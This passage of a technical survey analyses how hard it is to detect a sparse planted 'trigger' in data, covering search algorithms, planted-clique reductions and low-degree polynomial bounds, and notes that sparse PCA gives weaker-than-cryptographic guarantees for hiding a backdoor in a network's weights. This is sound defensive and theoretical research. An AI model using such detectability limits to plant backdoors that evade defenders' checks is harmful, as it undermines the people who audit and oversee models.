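Ding and colleagues' search over sets of ℓ coordinates has a running time between polynomial time and that of a full search, depending on ℓ. For each set and each choice of signs, their detection test computes the sample variance along the direction with entries ±1/√ℓ on those coordinates, and it keeps the highest variance.

Suppose that one of these directions lies entirely within the support of v and has the right signs. The variance along it is 1 + θℓ/k, so the signal grows in proportion to ℓ. The number of directions is at most (2d)^ℓ, and by the union bound the highest excess in clean data is of order √(ℓ log d/n), which grows only like √ℓ. The signal wins when

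θ is above roughly k√(log d/(ℓn)), or equivalently when ℓ is above roughly k² log d/(θ²n).

Searching over sets four times as large therefore halves the spike strength the test needs. The running time is about d^ℓ, which grows like exp(k²/(nθ²)), ignoring logarithms in the exponent. When θ is constant and n is proportional to d, this is the exp(k²/d) given earlier. At k = d^0.6, the exponent is about d^0.2, compared with d^0.6 for a full search.

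Holtzman, Soffer and Vilenchik (2019), in *A greedy anytime algorithm for sparse PCA*, independently found a method with the same scaling. It tries every small set of coordinates as a seed, scores each remaining coordinate by its covariances with the seed, and adds the highest-scoring ones until the set has k members. It then keeps the completed set whose block has the largest eigenvalue. A seed inside the true support works if the rest of the support stands out from the noise, which again requires a seed of about k² log n/(θ²n) coordinates.

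They tested the method with n = d = 1,000, k = 8 and θ = 0.5, half the strength required for detection by the largest eigenvalue. With seeds of one or two coordinates, the method identified more of the support than diagonal thresholding, covariance thresholding or a regression-based method did. With seeds of three coordinates, it did better than a full search stopped after the same amount of time. None of the methods found the whole support on average. The experiments tested only recovery, and used only data drawn from the spiked model.

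Near k = √d, both methods need sets of about log d coordinates to improve on covariance thresholding, so they run in time d^(log d), which is slightly more than polynomial. Novikov removed this logarithm with an estimator that runs in time d^(O(t)) and needs a spike of order k√(log(2 + td/k²)/(tn)). When k is near √d, a large enough constant t lowers the required spike by any fixed factor while the running time stays polynomial. The boundary between easy and hard is therefore defined only up to a constant factor there. Feldman and colleagues consider this algorithm mainly of theoretical interest because it relies heavily on the exact spiked model.

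### The worked instance in numbers

The table applies the formulas to n = 5,000 and d = 3,072, for triggers on 9 coordinates and on 55 (about √d). It sets all constants to 1, including those in the running times.

| Test | Order of the spike strength needed | k = 9 | k = 55 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | √(k log(d/k)/n) | 0.10 | 0.21 | dᵏ |
| Search over sets of ℓ = 3 | k√(log d/(3n)) | 0.21 | 1.3 | d³ |
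| Covariance thresholding | k√(log(2 + d/k²)/n) | 0.24 | 0.82 | nd² |
| Largest diagonal entry | k√(log d/n) | 0.36 | 2.2 | nd |
| Largest eigenvalue | √(d/n) | 0.78 | 0.78 | nd² |

At k = 9, the diagonal test needs a spike 3.5 times as strong as exhaustive search does. At k = 55, the best fast test is the largest eigenvalue, which needs a spike 3.7 times as strong. The gap at this size is a factor of about four in θ, or somewhat less at k = 9 if the defender uses covariance thresholding. Since θ is proportional to the square of the shift a, this is only a factor of about two in how much the trigger changes each coordinate.

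The true constants make a considerable difference. For k = 9 and error rates of 5 percent, exhaustive search works from about θ = 0.30, as calculated above, and a similar calculation for the largest diagonal entry gives 0.66, so the ratio is closer to two than to four. Exhaustive search therefore requires a trigger shift of 0.84 standard deviations, and the diagonal test requires 1.24. For k = 55, the same counting argument guarantees success for exhaustive search only from about θ = 0.68, barely below the threshold of 0.78 for the largest eigenvalue, although the search may succeed at smaller θ. The guarantees are even weaker for data that are not Gaussian. Berthet and Rigollet prove the same orders of magnitude for a broad class of such data, but one of their constants is 352.

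A trigger with a shift of one standard deviation on nine coordinates, at θ = 0.43, falls between the two figures for k = 9. Exhaustive search would detect it almost every time but would take two billion years. The diagonal test would detect it about 29 percent of the time. In the idealised model, the search over sets of three coordinates would almost always detect it, and would take about 20 seconds to cover 1.9 × 10¹⁰ directions at a billion per second. In clean data, the highest sample variance among these directions stays below 1.16 with 95 percent probability. The nine affected coordinates contain 84 sets of three, each with a true variance of 1.14 along the matching direction, and the highest of their sample variances is typically about 1.19, which is above the 1.16 limit for clean data.

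The gap becomes a practical obstacle in larger problems. More samples alone do not change it much, because all the thresholds in the table fall like 1/√n and their ratios stay the same. The gap depends mainly on k and d. For small k, the ratio of the diagonal test's threshold to that of exhaustive search grows roughly like √k. At k = √d, the same ratio for the largest eigenvalue test is √(2√d/log d), which rises from 3.7 at d = 3,072 to 8.1 at d = 150,528, the size of a 224 by 224 colour image.

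With d = 150,528, as many samples as coordinates, a trigger on 200 coordinates and constants again set to 1, exhaustive search can detect a spike of about 0.09. Covariance thresholding needs a spike of 0.68, and a test based on the largest eigenvalue needs 1. To detect a spike of 0.5, the intermediate algorithms would have to search more than 10⁵⁷ sets of about 13 coordinates each.

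## Hardness inherited from the planted clique problem

Theorists have proved that a fast test that worked in the hard region would also solve planted clique, a problem on random graphs that researchers have been unable to solve efficiently since the 1990s. This is weaker than proving that fast tests must fail there, which nobody has done. The argument turns a graph into a dataset so that a graph with a hidden clique becomes data with a hidden sparse spike.

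### A clique hidden in a random graph

In a random graph on N vertices, a fair coin toss for each pair decides whether an edge joins them. A clique is a set of vertices in which an edge joins every pair. In the planted version, someone picks K vertices at random and adds all the missing edges among them. The detection problem is to decide, from the graph alone, whether it contains a planted clique.

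Random graphs contain small cliques by chance. The expected number of cliques with m vertices is "N choose m" times 2^(−m(m−1)/2), because all m(m−1)/2 possible edges must be present, each with probability 1/2. This number falls below 1 when m reaches about 2 log₂N, so a clearly larger clique was almost certainly planted. Checking every set of that size takes N^O(log N) time. This is quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of N but much more slowly than exponential time. With a million vertices, 2 log₂N is about 40, and there are roughly 10¹⁹² sets of 40 vertices.

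Fast methods need a much larger clique. In a random graph with a million vertices, each vertex has about 500,000 neighbours, give or take 500. Belonging to a clique of K vertices adds about K/2 more. If the clique has 1,000 vertices (K = √N), each member gains about 500 neighbours. This does not stand out, because the best-connected vertex in a purely random graph has about 2,400 more neighbours than average. Counting neighbours examines one vertex at a time, much as the diagonal test for sparse PCA examines one coordinate at a time. The largest eigenvalue of the graph's matrix combines evidence from all the edges and reveals cliques of about √N vertices.

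Slower algorithms can find cliques smaller than √N by a constant factor. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* gives the best known trade-off, in which each halving of the clique size adds about one to the exponent of the running time. For example, finding a clique of 0.076√N vertices now takes about N^4.2 steps, down from N^5. A clique of N^0.4 vertices is smaller than √N by a factor of N^0.1, so the number of halvings grows with log N and the running time is quasi-polynomial again.

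### The conjecture and its support

In Brennan and Bresler's statement of the planted clique conjecture, if K stays below N^β for some fixed β < 1/2, then the two error rates of any randomised polynomial-time test add up to at least 1 in the limit. The conjecture therefore rules out weak as well as strong detection in polynomial time.

The exact formulation of the planted clique conjecture seems to matter little. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, prove that most versions are equivalent, including those where the algorithm must find the clique itself and those that differ in how often it must succeed.

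Much of the evidence consists of proofs that particular kinds of algorithm fail below √N. A summary of *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* lists several, including constant-depth circuits and statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages. Low-degree polynomials also fail, as does the Metropolis process, a random walk used to grow a clique. These proofs don't rely on unproven assumptions, but some other kind of algorithm might still succeed.

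The results for the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly large semidefinite relaxations, are slightly weaker. At level d, the proven bound covers cliques of size up to N^(1/2 − c√(d/log N)) for a constant c, which is just below √N.

In *Average-Case Hardness of Binary-Encoded Clique in Proof and Communication Complexity*, de Rezende, Engström and colleagues (2026) prove exponential lower bounds for the related task of establishing that a graph has no large clique. This supports the conjecture less strongly than it may appear to, because a detector only has to be right about most graphs and does not have to prove its answer for any of them.

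### What an average-case reduction has to do

The reductions taught in a first course on complexity are worst-case reductions. They turn any instance of one problem into some instance of another, and the output need not look like a typical instance. Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel (2019), in *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure*, give the example of the standard reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula made of three-variable clauses. The reduction produces a graph with a cluster of seven vertices for each clause, so even a random formula yields a graph that looks nothing like a random graph.

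That would be useless here. A test for sparse PCA comes with a guarantee for data from N(0, I) and N(0, I + θvvᵀ), and it may behave arbitrarily on anything else. An average-case reduction is therefore a fast randomised map A that satisfies two conditions at once:

- If G is a purely random graph, A(G) has nearly the distribution of n samples from N(0, I).
- If G has a planted clique, A(G) has nearly the distribution of n samples from N(0, I + θvvᵀ) for some k-sparse v.

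The same map has to do both without any information about whether a clique is present or where it is. "Nearly" refers to total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A test raising an alarm is one such event, so if the two distances add up to δ and a sparse PCA test has error rates that add up to e, then applying A and running the test gives a clique detector whose error rates add up to at most e + δ. The distances also add up when a map has several steps, so simple steps can form a complicated reduction.

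Such maps are hard to construct, even between problems that look almost identical. According to Brennan and colleagues, nobody knows whether the conjecture for graphs with edge probability 0.5 implies the conjecture for edge probability 0.49.

### Rows of the graph as samples

The obvious approach is to write the graph as an N × N matrix, with +1 for an edge and −1 for a missing edge, and treat each row as one sample. The K rows for clique vertices have +1 in every clique column, except on the diagonal, and all other entries are random signs. This is the trigger model from before, with poison fraction ε = K/N and a shift of 1 in the affected coordinates. If k of the columns belong to clique vertices, the formula θ = ε(1 − ε)ka² gives a spike of about kK/N.

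Berthet and Rigollet (2013) obtained a bound of this form in the first reduction from planted clique to sparse PCA that covers all polynomial-time tests. Under the conjecture, K can be almost √N, and n and d are proportional to N, so the bound is roughly k/√n, the spike strength at which the best fast tests start to work when k is at most about √n.

However, the rows of a graph are not Gaussian, so a test that works on Gaussian data might still fail on them. Berthet and Rigollet therefore changed the problem to require that a test work for every distribution in the broad class of Gaussian-like noise mentioned earlier. Wang, Berthet and Samworth (2016) proved a similar result for estimating v. The broad class is arguably more realistic for photographs, since nobody has an exact formula for clean ones, but less realistic for a randomly initialised network, where the noise is exactly Gaussian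 and a detector may exploit that fact.

Gao, Ma and Zhou (2017) gave the first lower bound for exactly Gaussian noise. Their bound applies to tests that do not know the spike's exact parameters, and Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel extended it to tests that do. They first replace the entries of the graph's adjacency matrix with Gaussian numbers with mean μ inside the clique's K × K block and mean 0 elsewhere. They then apply a random rotation that mixes the samples but not the coordinates, which spreads the clique's signal evenly over all the samples. The squared means in the block add up to μ²K², so spreading them over n samples gives a spike of strength μ²K²/n.

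In both papers, k = K, so the lower bound is about k²/n. Brennan and Bresler point out that this bound matches the performance of the best fast tests only near k = √n and θ = 1. For k = n^0.4, the statistical threshold is about n^−0.3, the reductions prove hardness up to n^−0.2, and the best fast tests need n^−0.1. For k below n^(1/3), k²/n is smaller than the statistical threshold √(k/n), so the reductions cover only spike strengths at which no test works.

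Brennan and colleagues also proved the first tight bound for k well above √n. When d is at most proportional to n, no fast test works if θ tends to zero slightly faster than some power of 1/log n, and the largest-eigenvalue test achieves this bound. The bound requires v to have about as many positive as negative entries. If one sign has a clear majority, adding up each sample's coordinates gives a better test. For n proportional to d, this test closes the detection gap between fast tests and tests with unlimited computation at about k = n^(2/3).

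### From a clique to a covariance matrix

Treating rows as samples loses signal because a planted clique is sparse in both directions, occupying K rows and the same K columns, while sparse PCA data is sparse only across coordinates. The samples in sparse PCA are independent, and all of them carry the spike, so a map from rows to samples has to remove the sparsity across rows.

Brennan and Bresler observed that the graph's matrix resembles the sample covariance matrix, because the signal in each is confined to a few rows and a few columns. In the covariance matrix, the spike adds θ/k to each off-diagonal entry in its block, where the noise has size 1/√n. In the ±1 matrix of the graph, the clique shifts each entry of its block by 1, and the noise also has size 1. The signal-to-noise ratios are equal when θ = k/√n, which is exactly where the best fast tests stop working. Their reduction therefore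 builds a covariance matrix from the graph and then constructs samples from that matrix.

The construction needs several independent graphs with the same hidden clique but starts with only one, so it clones that graph. To make two copies, it keeps each existing edge in both. For each missing edge, it adds an edge to only the first copy with probability 0.414, to only the second with probability 0.414, and to neither with probability 0.172. Outside the clique, each pair of vertices then has an edge in a given copy with probability 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, independently of the other copy. Inside the clique, both copies have all the edges. Cloning weakens the contrast between edge probabilities outside and inside the clique, from 0.5 against 1 to 0.71 against 1. Because a graph's adjacency matrix is symmetric, one copy supplies the entries above the diagonal and another supplies those below.

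A spike also raises k of the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix. A graph has no edges from a vertex to itself, so the diagonal of its adjacency matrix is empty. The reduction has to put ones at the clique's diagonal positions, but the clique's location is unknown, so it puts a one at every original vertex and hides the excess. To do this, it scatters the N vertices at random through a matrix at least 1.42 times as large, fills the new off-diagonal entries with random edges, and adds just enough ones at the new diagonal positions to make the total number of ones on the diagonal look random. This causes an error of order K/√N, which tends to zero because K is well below √N.

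Each entry is still 0 or 1 and has to become a normal random number with mean μ inside the clique's block and mean 0 outside. The reduction replaces each edge with a draw from N(μ, 1) and each missing edge with a draw from whatever distribution makes the mixture of edges and non-edges equal to N(0, 1). Clique entries are always edges, so they have mean μ, while background entries have mean 0. The balancing distribution exists only if μ is small, of order 1/√log N, because a larger μ would require negative probabilities at large values. This limit on μ is one source of the logarithms in the final theorem.

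*Assembling the covariance matrix.* Write a sample with a spike as x = z + √θ g v, where z is clean and g is an independent standard normal number. Then

xxᵀ = zzᵀ + √θ g(zvᵀ + vzᵀ) + θg²vvᵀ.

Summed over all samples, the last term gives a block on the support of v, much like a clique. The middle terms add random variation in the rows and columns of the support, and a convincing imitation of the data has to include them. The first term is the covariance matrix of clean data, whose entries depend on one another in complicated ways. But if n is much larger than the cube of the matrix's dimension, a theorem from random matrix theory shows that those entries are nearly indistinguishable from independent Gaussian numbers. The whole matrix is then close to a sum of independent pieces, and Brennan and Bresler build each piece from a different clone. For the middle terms they use a version of the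 random rotation, which wastes signal but still leaves the little that these terms need.

The remaining step is to find samples that have this covariance matrix. Let the columns of a matrix X be n Gaussian samples. Mixing the columns by a rotation changes neither XXᵀ nor the distribution of X. So, given S = XXᵀ, multiplying the square root of S by a matrix with randomly chosen orthonormal rows produces a valid X. This is called inverse Wishart sampling because S has a Wishart distribution. The samples follow the true covariance I + θvvᵀ, even though the procedure uses only the noisy matrix S. Adding coordinates of pure noise raises the dimension to d.

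### The two theorems

The table gives the ranges, with logarithmic factors omitted from the spike strengths.

| Assumption: no fast test detects cliques of size | Sparsity | No fast test detects spikes up to | What the tester knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| o(N^α), for a fixed α ≤ 1/2 | k at most n^(α/3) and d^α | k/√n | k and θ exactly |
| o(√N) | k well below √n and √d | k/√n | k and θ approximately |
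| o(√N) | k well above √n, with d at most proportional to n | 1 | k and θ approximately |

The first row is the main theorem of Brennan and Bresler. The power is α/3 because the assembly step must turn a graph with N vertices into at least about N³ samples. A clique of N^α vertices then gives a sparsity of about n^(α/3). The condition on d is natural because, at θ = k/√n, the total-variance test has a signal-to-noise ratio of k/√(2d) and would begin to work if k were as large as √d.

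Weakening the assumption shortens the range of k but, surprisingly, does not weaken the bound on θ. Suppose someone found a fast algorithm for planted cliques of N^0.3 vertices. The standard conjecture would be false, but its version for α = 0.29 could still hold, and in that case the best fast tests for sparse PCA would still be optimal up to logarithms for k up to about n^0.097. With the earlier reductions, a conjecture limited to α ≤ 1/3 would not have implied any gap. Conversely, a fast test that clearly beat k/√n for k = n^β with β arbitrarily small would detect planted cliques smaller than any fixed power of N. The gap for very sparse spikes is therefore considerably more secure than the planted clique conjecture itself.

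Even with the full conjecture, α = 1/2, the main theorem reaches only k = n^(1/6). The result in the second row extends the range to √n. Its argument starts near k = √n and θ = 1, where the random rotation is already tight, and keeps only a random fraction ρ of the coordinates. This leaves about ρk of the support. The remaining part of v has squared length ρ, so the spike shrinks to ρθ. The new sparsity is ρ√n and the new strength is ρ, so the strength still equals the sparsity divided by √n.

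The second row allows slight variation in k and θ because the number of support coordinates that survive this thinning fluctuates. The third row allows it because Brennan and colleagues proved that bound by reflection cloning, which spreads a hidden structure over more coordinates while preserving its signal but does not produce exactly the standard spiked model. A test that relied on exact values of k and θ could in principle escape both bounds, but it would be a strange test, and an attacker has little reason to tell a defender those values.

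### How much protection the theorems give

These results are asymptotic and depend on a conjecture. At the sizes in the worked instance, the proofs do not establish hardness. For n = 5,000 samples, the condition that n exceed N³ allows a graph of at most 17 vertices, whose largest clique can be found instantly. The other reduction also fails at this size. By the formula in Brennan and Bresler's lemma on random rotations, a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix with k near √n, about 71, yields a spike of at most 0.00014, far below what even exhaustive search can detect. With the constant in the statistical threshold set to 1, that formula gives a detectable spike at k = √n only from about 10²¹ samples. The proofs are surely loose, and the gap may well appear at much smaller sample sizes, but for datasets of realistic size the evidence for it is the failure of known algorithms rather than a theorem.

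The reductions also cannot show that detection in sparse PCA takes more than quasi-polynomial time, because planted clique itself has a quasi-polynomial algorithm. The algorithms of Ding and colleagues take roughly exp(k²/(nθ²)) time, which is much longer in most of the hard region. The reductions cannot show whether that much time is necessary.

A test's advantage is 1 minus the sum of its two error rates, so a blind guess has advantage 0. The planted clique conjecture implies that the advantage of every fast test tends to zero (is o(1)). A further limit is that it does not imply how quickly this happens. Cryptographers usually ask for a negligible advantage, one that shrinks faster than every fixed power of 1/N.

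Planted clique does not guarantee that every efficient test has a negligible advantage in the cryptographic sense, and counting edges is enough to show this. Planting a clique of K vertices in a random graph of N vertices adds about K²/4 edges, while the total fluctuates by about 0.35N, so the count has an advantage of about 0.28K²/N. For a clique of 100 vertices among a million, that is 0.3 percent, which is tiny but not negligible. Sparse PCA behaves in the same way. With k = 9, d = 3,072 and θ = k/√n, the total-variance test has an advantage of about 4.6 percent. Using sparse PCA to hide a backdoor in a network's weights therefore gives a weaker guarantee than cryptographic undetectability.

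*Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2025) constructs a public-key encryption scheme from planted clique and an assumption about noisy linear equations. The November 2026 version assumes only that fast algorithms have an advantage of at most 1/3, so the scheme's security has to come from the construction built on that assumption.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

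In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), one of the best-known hardness assumptions in computer science. ETH held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, where n is now the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that needs fewer steps and also counts the solutions. OpenAI's algorithm runs in about 2^(n log log n/√log n) time, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

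Some well-known lower bounds for clique problems did rest on ETH. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, lists two. Under ETH, finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph takes exponential time, and finding a clique of size k takes time N^Ω(k), so trying every set of k vertices is essentially optimal. Fortnow adds that these bounds could still be true without ETH, but the first is now known to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the refutation implies a subexponential algorithm for finding the largest independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them. Swapping edges and non-edges turns this into an algorithm for the largest clique.

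The refutation of ETH does not weaken the planted clique conjecture, or the hardness results for sparse PCA that rest on it, because nobody had derived the conjecture from ETH. ETH concerns the worst case, the hardest formulas of each size, while planted clique concerns the average case, typical random graphs. Some results even suggest that average-case hardness cannot in general be derived from worst-case hardness.

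The new algorithms also don't help find planted cliques. Planted clique already has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, and a subexponential time bound is much weaker. For a million vertices, exhaustive search checks about 2^638 sets, while the new bound for 3-SAT, with one variable per vertex and a constant of 1, comes to more than 2^700,000 steps. In practice the number of steps would be even higher. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) calculates that, for formulas of bounded density, the running time certified by OpenAI's proof does not beat brute force until the input size exceeds 2 to the power of a billion.

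Soon afterwards, *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (Alman, Li and colleagues, 2026) refuted the hyperclique conjecture with a proof obtained mainly by ChatGPT 6 Pro. A hyperclique is the analogue of a clique when each edge joins more than two vertices. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) reports refuting a similar hypothesis about ordinary cliques of fixed size k. These results are closer to planted clique, because a faster search for small cliques would speed up the quasi-polynomial algorithm. But they too concern worst cases, and they lower an exponent that grows with k. This kind of search would refute the planted clique conjecture only if the exponent stayed bounded while the clique size grew like log N.

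A problem whose hardness was not derived from ETH may still be vulnerable to the method behind the new 3-SAT algorithms. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note written by ChatGPT under Smart's direction, extends that method from worst-case formulas to some versions of learning with errors, an average-case problem that underlies modern encryption. The attack depends on several assumptions and is far from practical. A similar attack on planted clique would have to run in polynomial time to matter, which is a much stronger requirement than subexponential time.

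No such attack appears to have followed by early December 2026. AI has affected the problem in smaller ways. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from early October, lists no titles that mention planted clique, but it includes a method for multiplying N × N matrices in about N^2.25 steps. One of the September algorithms for planted clique relies on matrix multiplication, so its running time for cliques of √N/3 vertices falls from N^2.37 to N^2.25, though the barrier at √N remains.

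A proof of the conjecture is not in sight either, since it would also prove that P ≠ NP. Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that he expects no proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

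## Evidence from low-degree polynomials and its limits

The reductions from planted clique depend on a conjecture. Another line of work proves, without assuming a conjecture, that a large family of tests fails in the same regime. Each test computes a polynomial of limited degree in the data and reports a detection if the value is high. Extending this result to all fast tests requires another conjecture, and mathematicians refuted its general form in 2025 and 2026.

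### Tests that compute a polynomial

Some of the earlier tests are polynomials in the nd numbers that make up the data. The total-variance test is a sum of squares, so it has degree 2. The sum of the squared covariances over all pairs of coordinates has degree 4, because each covariance is a sum of products of two numbers. About k²/2 pairs have a true covariance of magnitude θ/k, which raises this sum by about θ²/2. In clean data the sum fluctuates by d/n or more, so its signal-to-noise ratio is at most about θ²n/(2d). For the trigger with a shift of one standard deviation (θ = 0.43), the ratio is at most about 0.15, compared with 0.39 for the total-variance test. Neither ratio depends on k, so neither test benefits from sparsity.

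Polynomials of higher degree can benefit. The largest diagonal entry of Σ̂ is not a polynomial, but one can raise each coordinate's excess variance to an even power p and sum the results. The largest of the d terms is at least 1/d of the sum, so the p-th root of the sum is at most d^(1/p) times the largest excess. With p = log d, about 8 in the worked instance, this factor is e ≈ 2.7 and the polynomial has degree 16.

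A low-degree polynomial can also detect a change in the largest eigenvalue, as Wein explains. The sum of the p-th powers of all eigenvalues is the trace of Σ̂ᵖ, a polynomial of degree 2p in the data. A trigger with a shift of two standard deviations raises the largest eigenvalue from 3.18 to 3.68. Once p reaches 55, which means degree 110, the p-th power of that single eigenvalue exceeds the whole sum for clean data, even if all 3,072 clean eigenvalues were as large as 3.18. For any fixed ratio between the two eigenvalues, the degree needed grows like log d, which is why "low" degree usually means a degree of about log d.

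### Separation and the quantity Adv

Let Q be the distribution of clean data and P the distribution of data with a spike in a random direction v. A polynomial f strongly separates P from Q if the gap between its means under P and Q is much larger than its standard deviation under either distribution. A cut-off halfway between the means then achieves strong detection, by Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. Weak separation requires only that the gap be at least a constant multiple of the standard deviations.

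To rule out separation, theorists bound a simpler ratio:

Adv(D) = the maximum of E_P[f] / √(E_Q[f²]) over all polynomials f of degree at most D.

"Adv" stands for "advantage", in a different sense from the earlier one. The constant polynomial f = 1 gives a ratio of 1, so Adv(D) is at least 1. If Adv(D) stays bounded as the problem grows, no polynomial of degree D strongly separates P from Q. If it tends to 1, none separates them even weakly. The ratio does not account for how much f varies under P, so it can only overstate how well f separates P from Q.

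Adv(D) has an explicit formula. Choose polynomials h₀, h₁, … that span all polynomials of degree at most D and are orthonormal under clean data, meaning that E_Q[hᵢhⱼ] is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Write f as a sum of terms aᵢhᵢ. Then E_Q[f²] is the sum of the aᵢ², and E_P[f] is the sum of the products aᵢE_P[hᵢ]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio is largest when each aᵢ is proportional to E_P[hᵢ], which gives

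Adv(D)² = Σᵢ (E_P[hᵢ])².

For independent standard normal numbers, the hᵢ are products of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, x, (x² − 1)/√2.

The case D = 2 can be worked out by hand. Suppose the non-zero entries of v have random signs. Each entry of v then has an average square of 1/d, so (x² − 1)/√2 has mean θ/(d√2) under P. There are nd such polynomials, one for each number in the data, and their squared means add up to nθ²/(2d). Every product of two different numbers has mean zero because the signs cancel. Therefore Adv(2)² = 1 + nθ²/(2d). The excess over 1 equals the square of the total-variance test's signal-to-noise ratio, so by this measure no other quadratic polynomial does better. If all entries of v are positive, the products contribute a further nθ²k²/(2d²), which corresponds to the test that sums the coordinates of each sample.

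### How the overlap of two supports sets the threshold

With no limit on the degree, the best f is the likelihood ratio L from the earlier lower bound for all tests, and Adv² equals 1 + Var(L). For two independent draws v and v′ of the hidden direction, with θ below 1, this is

E[(1 − θ²⟨v,v′⟩²)^(−n/2)],

where ⟨v,v′⟩ is the inner product. Expanding the expression as a power series gives terms numbered m = 0, 1, 2, …, and term m comes from Hermite polynomials of total degree exactly 2m. A limit on the degree therefore cuts off the series:

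Adv(D)² = Σ (n/2 + m − 1 choose m) θ²ᵐ E[⟨v,v′⟩²ᵐ], summed over m from 0 to D/2.

Whether the series converges depends on how much two random sparse directions overlap. If their supports share R coordinates, ⟨v,v′⟩ is a sum of R random signs divided by k. When k is well above √d, R is usually close to its average, k²/d, and the sum of signs behaves like a normal random number with variance k²/d. Dividing by k makes ⟨v,v′⟩² about g²/d, where g is a standard normal number. Because k cancels, typical pairs of sparse directions overlap as much as typical pairs of dense ones. For such pairs, term m is at most roughly (θ²n/d)ᵐ, so the series converges like a geometric series when θ is below √(d/n), the threshold for the largest eigenvalue.

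Pairs with unusually large overlaps matter more as m grows, because a higher power gives them more weight. Typical pairs still dominate while m is well below k²/d. Beyond that point, the rare pairs with large overlaps dominate and the terms can grow. Sparsity therefore begins to help a polynomial only when its degree reaches about k²/d.

The worked instance shows the effect of the cut-off. The variance of L there was about 0.12 at θ = 0.15. Identical supports account for 0.077 of this, although two random supports coincide with a probability of only about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶. Their contribution comes from terms near m = 57, which belong to polynomials of degree about 115, so a polynomial of degree 14 cannot use them.

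The table gives Adv(D)² from the formula, for random signs. The larger problem is the earlier one with n = d = 150,528.

| Problem | θ | D = 2 | D = 4 | D = 8 | D = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked instance, k = 9 | 0.15 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Worked instance, k = 9 | 0.43 | 1.15 | 1.6 | 5.3 | about 200 |
| Larger problem, k = 200 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.26 |

The largest shift in mean that a polynomial of degree D can achieve is the square root of Adv(D)² − 1, measured in its standard deviations on clean data. In the worked instance at θ = 0.43, the values grow quickly with D, which fits the earlier result that a search over sets of three coordinates would detect this trigger. In the larger problem, a polynomial of degree 14 can shift its mean by only half a standard deviation, compared with the 0.35 that the total-variance test already achieves, even though exhaustive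 search could detect a spike several times weaker.

### The theorem for sparse PCA

Wein states the general result for n proportional to d and a constant spike strength θ. If θ is below √(d/n) and D = o(k²/d), no polynomial of degree D strongly separates spiked data from clean data, although the total-variance test still separates them weakly.

The theorem, from Ding and colleagues, is vacuous for k below √d, where k²/d is less than 1. They also prove a version that covers smaller supports. For D = o(d), Adv(D) stays bounded if θ is at most k/√(nD) and clearly below √(d/(3n)). With D slightly above log d, this bound covers spikes weaker than k/√n by a factor slightly above √log d. The best fast tests start to work at about k/√n, so the bound and the tests differ only by logarithmic factors.

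Theorists use a rule of thumb to convert degree into running time. A polynomial of degree D in nd variables has roughly (nd)ᴰ terms, so evaluating it term by term takes about that many steps. Theorists then assume that other algorithms with a similar running time do no better. Under this assumption, the failure of polynomials up to degree k²/d suggests that detection takes about exp(k²/d) time. The search over small sets of coordinates achieves this running time, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

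Planted clique needs a much lower degree. For cliques of Nᵃ vertices with a below 1/2, Wein reports that every polynomial of degree o((log N/log log N)²) fails to achieve even weak separation. A degree of about log²N should be enough, because the quasi-polynomial search looks for a clique of about log N vertices, which has about log²N edges. By this measure, planted clique is one of the easiest of the hard problems, which may be why it reduces to so many others.

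The match between degree and running time is still partly unproven. As of 2025, nobody had written down a proof that polynomials of degree O(log d) strongly separate the two cases above the eigenvalue threshold, or that a degree of about k²/d is enough below it. Ding and colleagues do prove that Adv(D) grows without bound roughly where the known algorithms work. This is weaker than separation because Adv(D) ignores the variance under P. Adv(D) can even diverge where detection is statistically impossible, although in sparse PCA this does not happen for degrees well below k.

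### From polynomials to all fast algorithms

Some polynomials of very high degree are easy to compute. The determinant of an N × N matrix has degree N, and Gaussian elimination computes it in about N³ steps. So there is no general reason why a fast algorithm should behave like a low-degree polynomial, and the case for assuming that it does is mostly empirical. Wein lists dozens of statistical problems in which low-degree polynomials stop working at the same point as the best known algorithms. Many of those algorithms, including most methods based on eigenvalues, are close to polynomials of degree about log N.

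In a 2018 doctoral thesis, Samuel Hopkins turned this pattern into a precise conjecture. If Adv(D) stays bounded for some D of at least (log N)^(1+c), with c > 0 fixed, then no polynomial-time test should achieve strong detection, provided that three conditions hold:

- The entries of the clean data are independent.
- Relabelling the underlying items, such as the vertices of a graph, does not change the distribution of the planted data.
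- The test has to work even after someone replaces a small constant fraction of the planted data's entries with clean ones.

Counterexamples show why the conjecture needs each of its three conditions, but the two newest satisfy all three. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refutes the version for longer running times, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refutes the polynomial-time version.

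| Problem | What beats low-degree polynomials | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Equations modulo 2 with a planted solution | Gaussian elimination | Noise |
| Vector of ±1 entries hidden in a random subspace | Lattice basis reduction | Noise |
| Hidden word of an error-correcting code (Holmgren and Wein) | Decoding | Symmetry |
| Matrices whose clean entries are dependent (Buhai and colleagues) | Largest eigenvalue | Independence |
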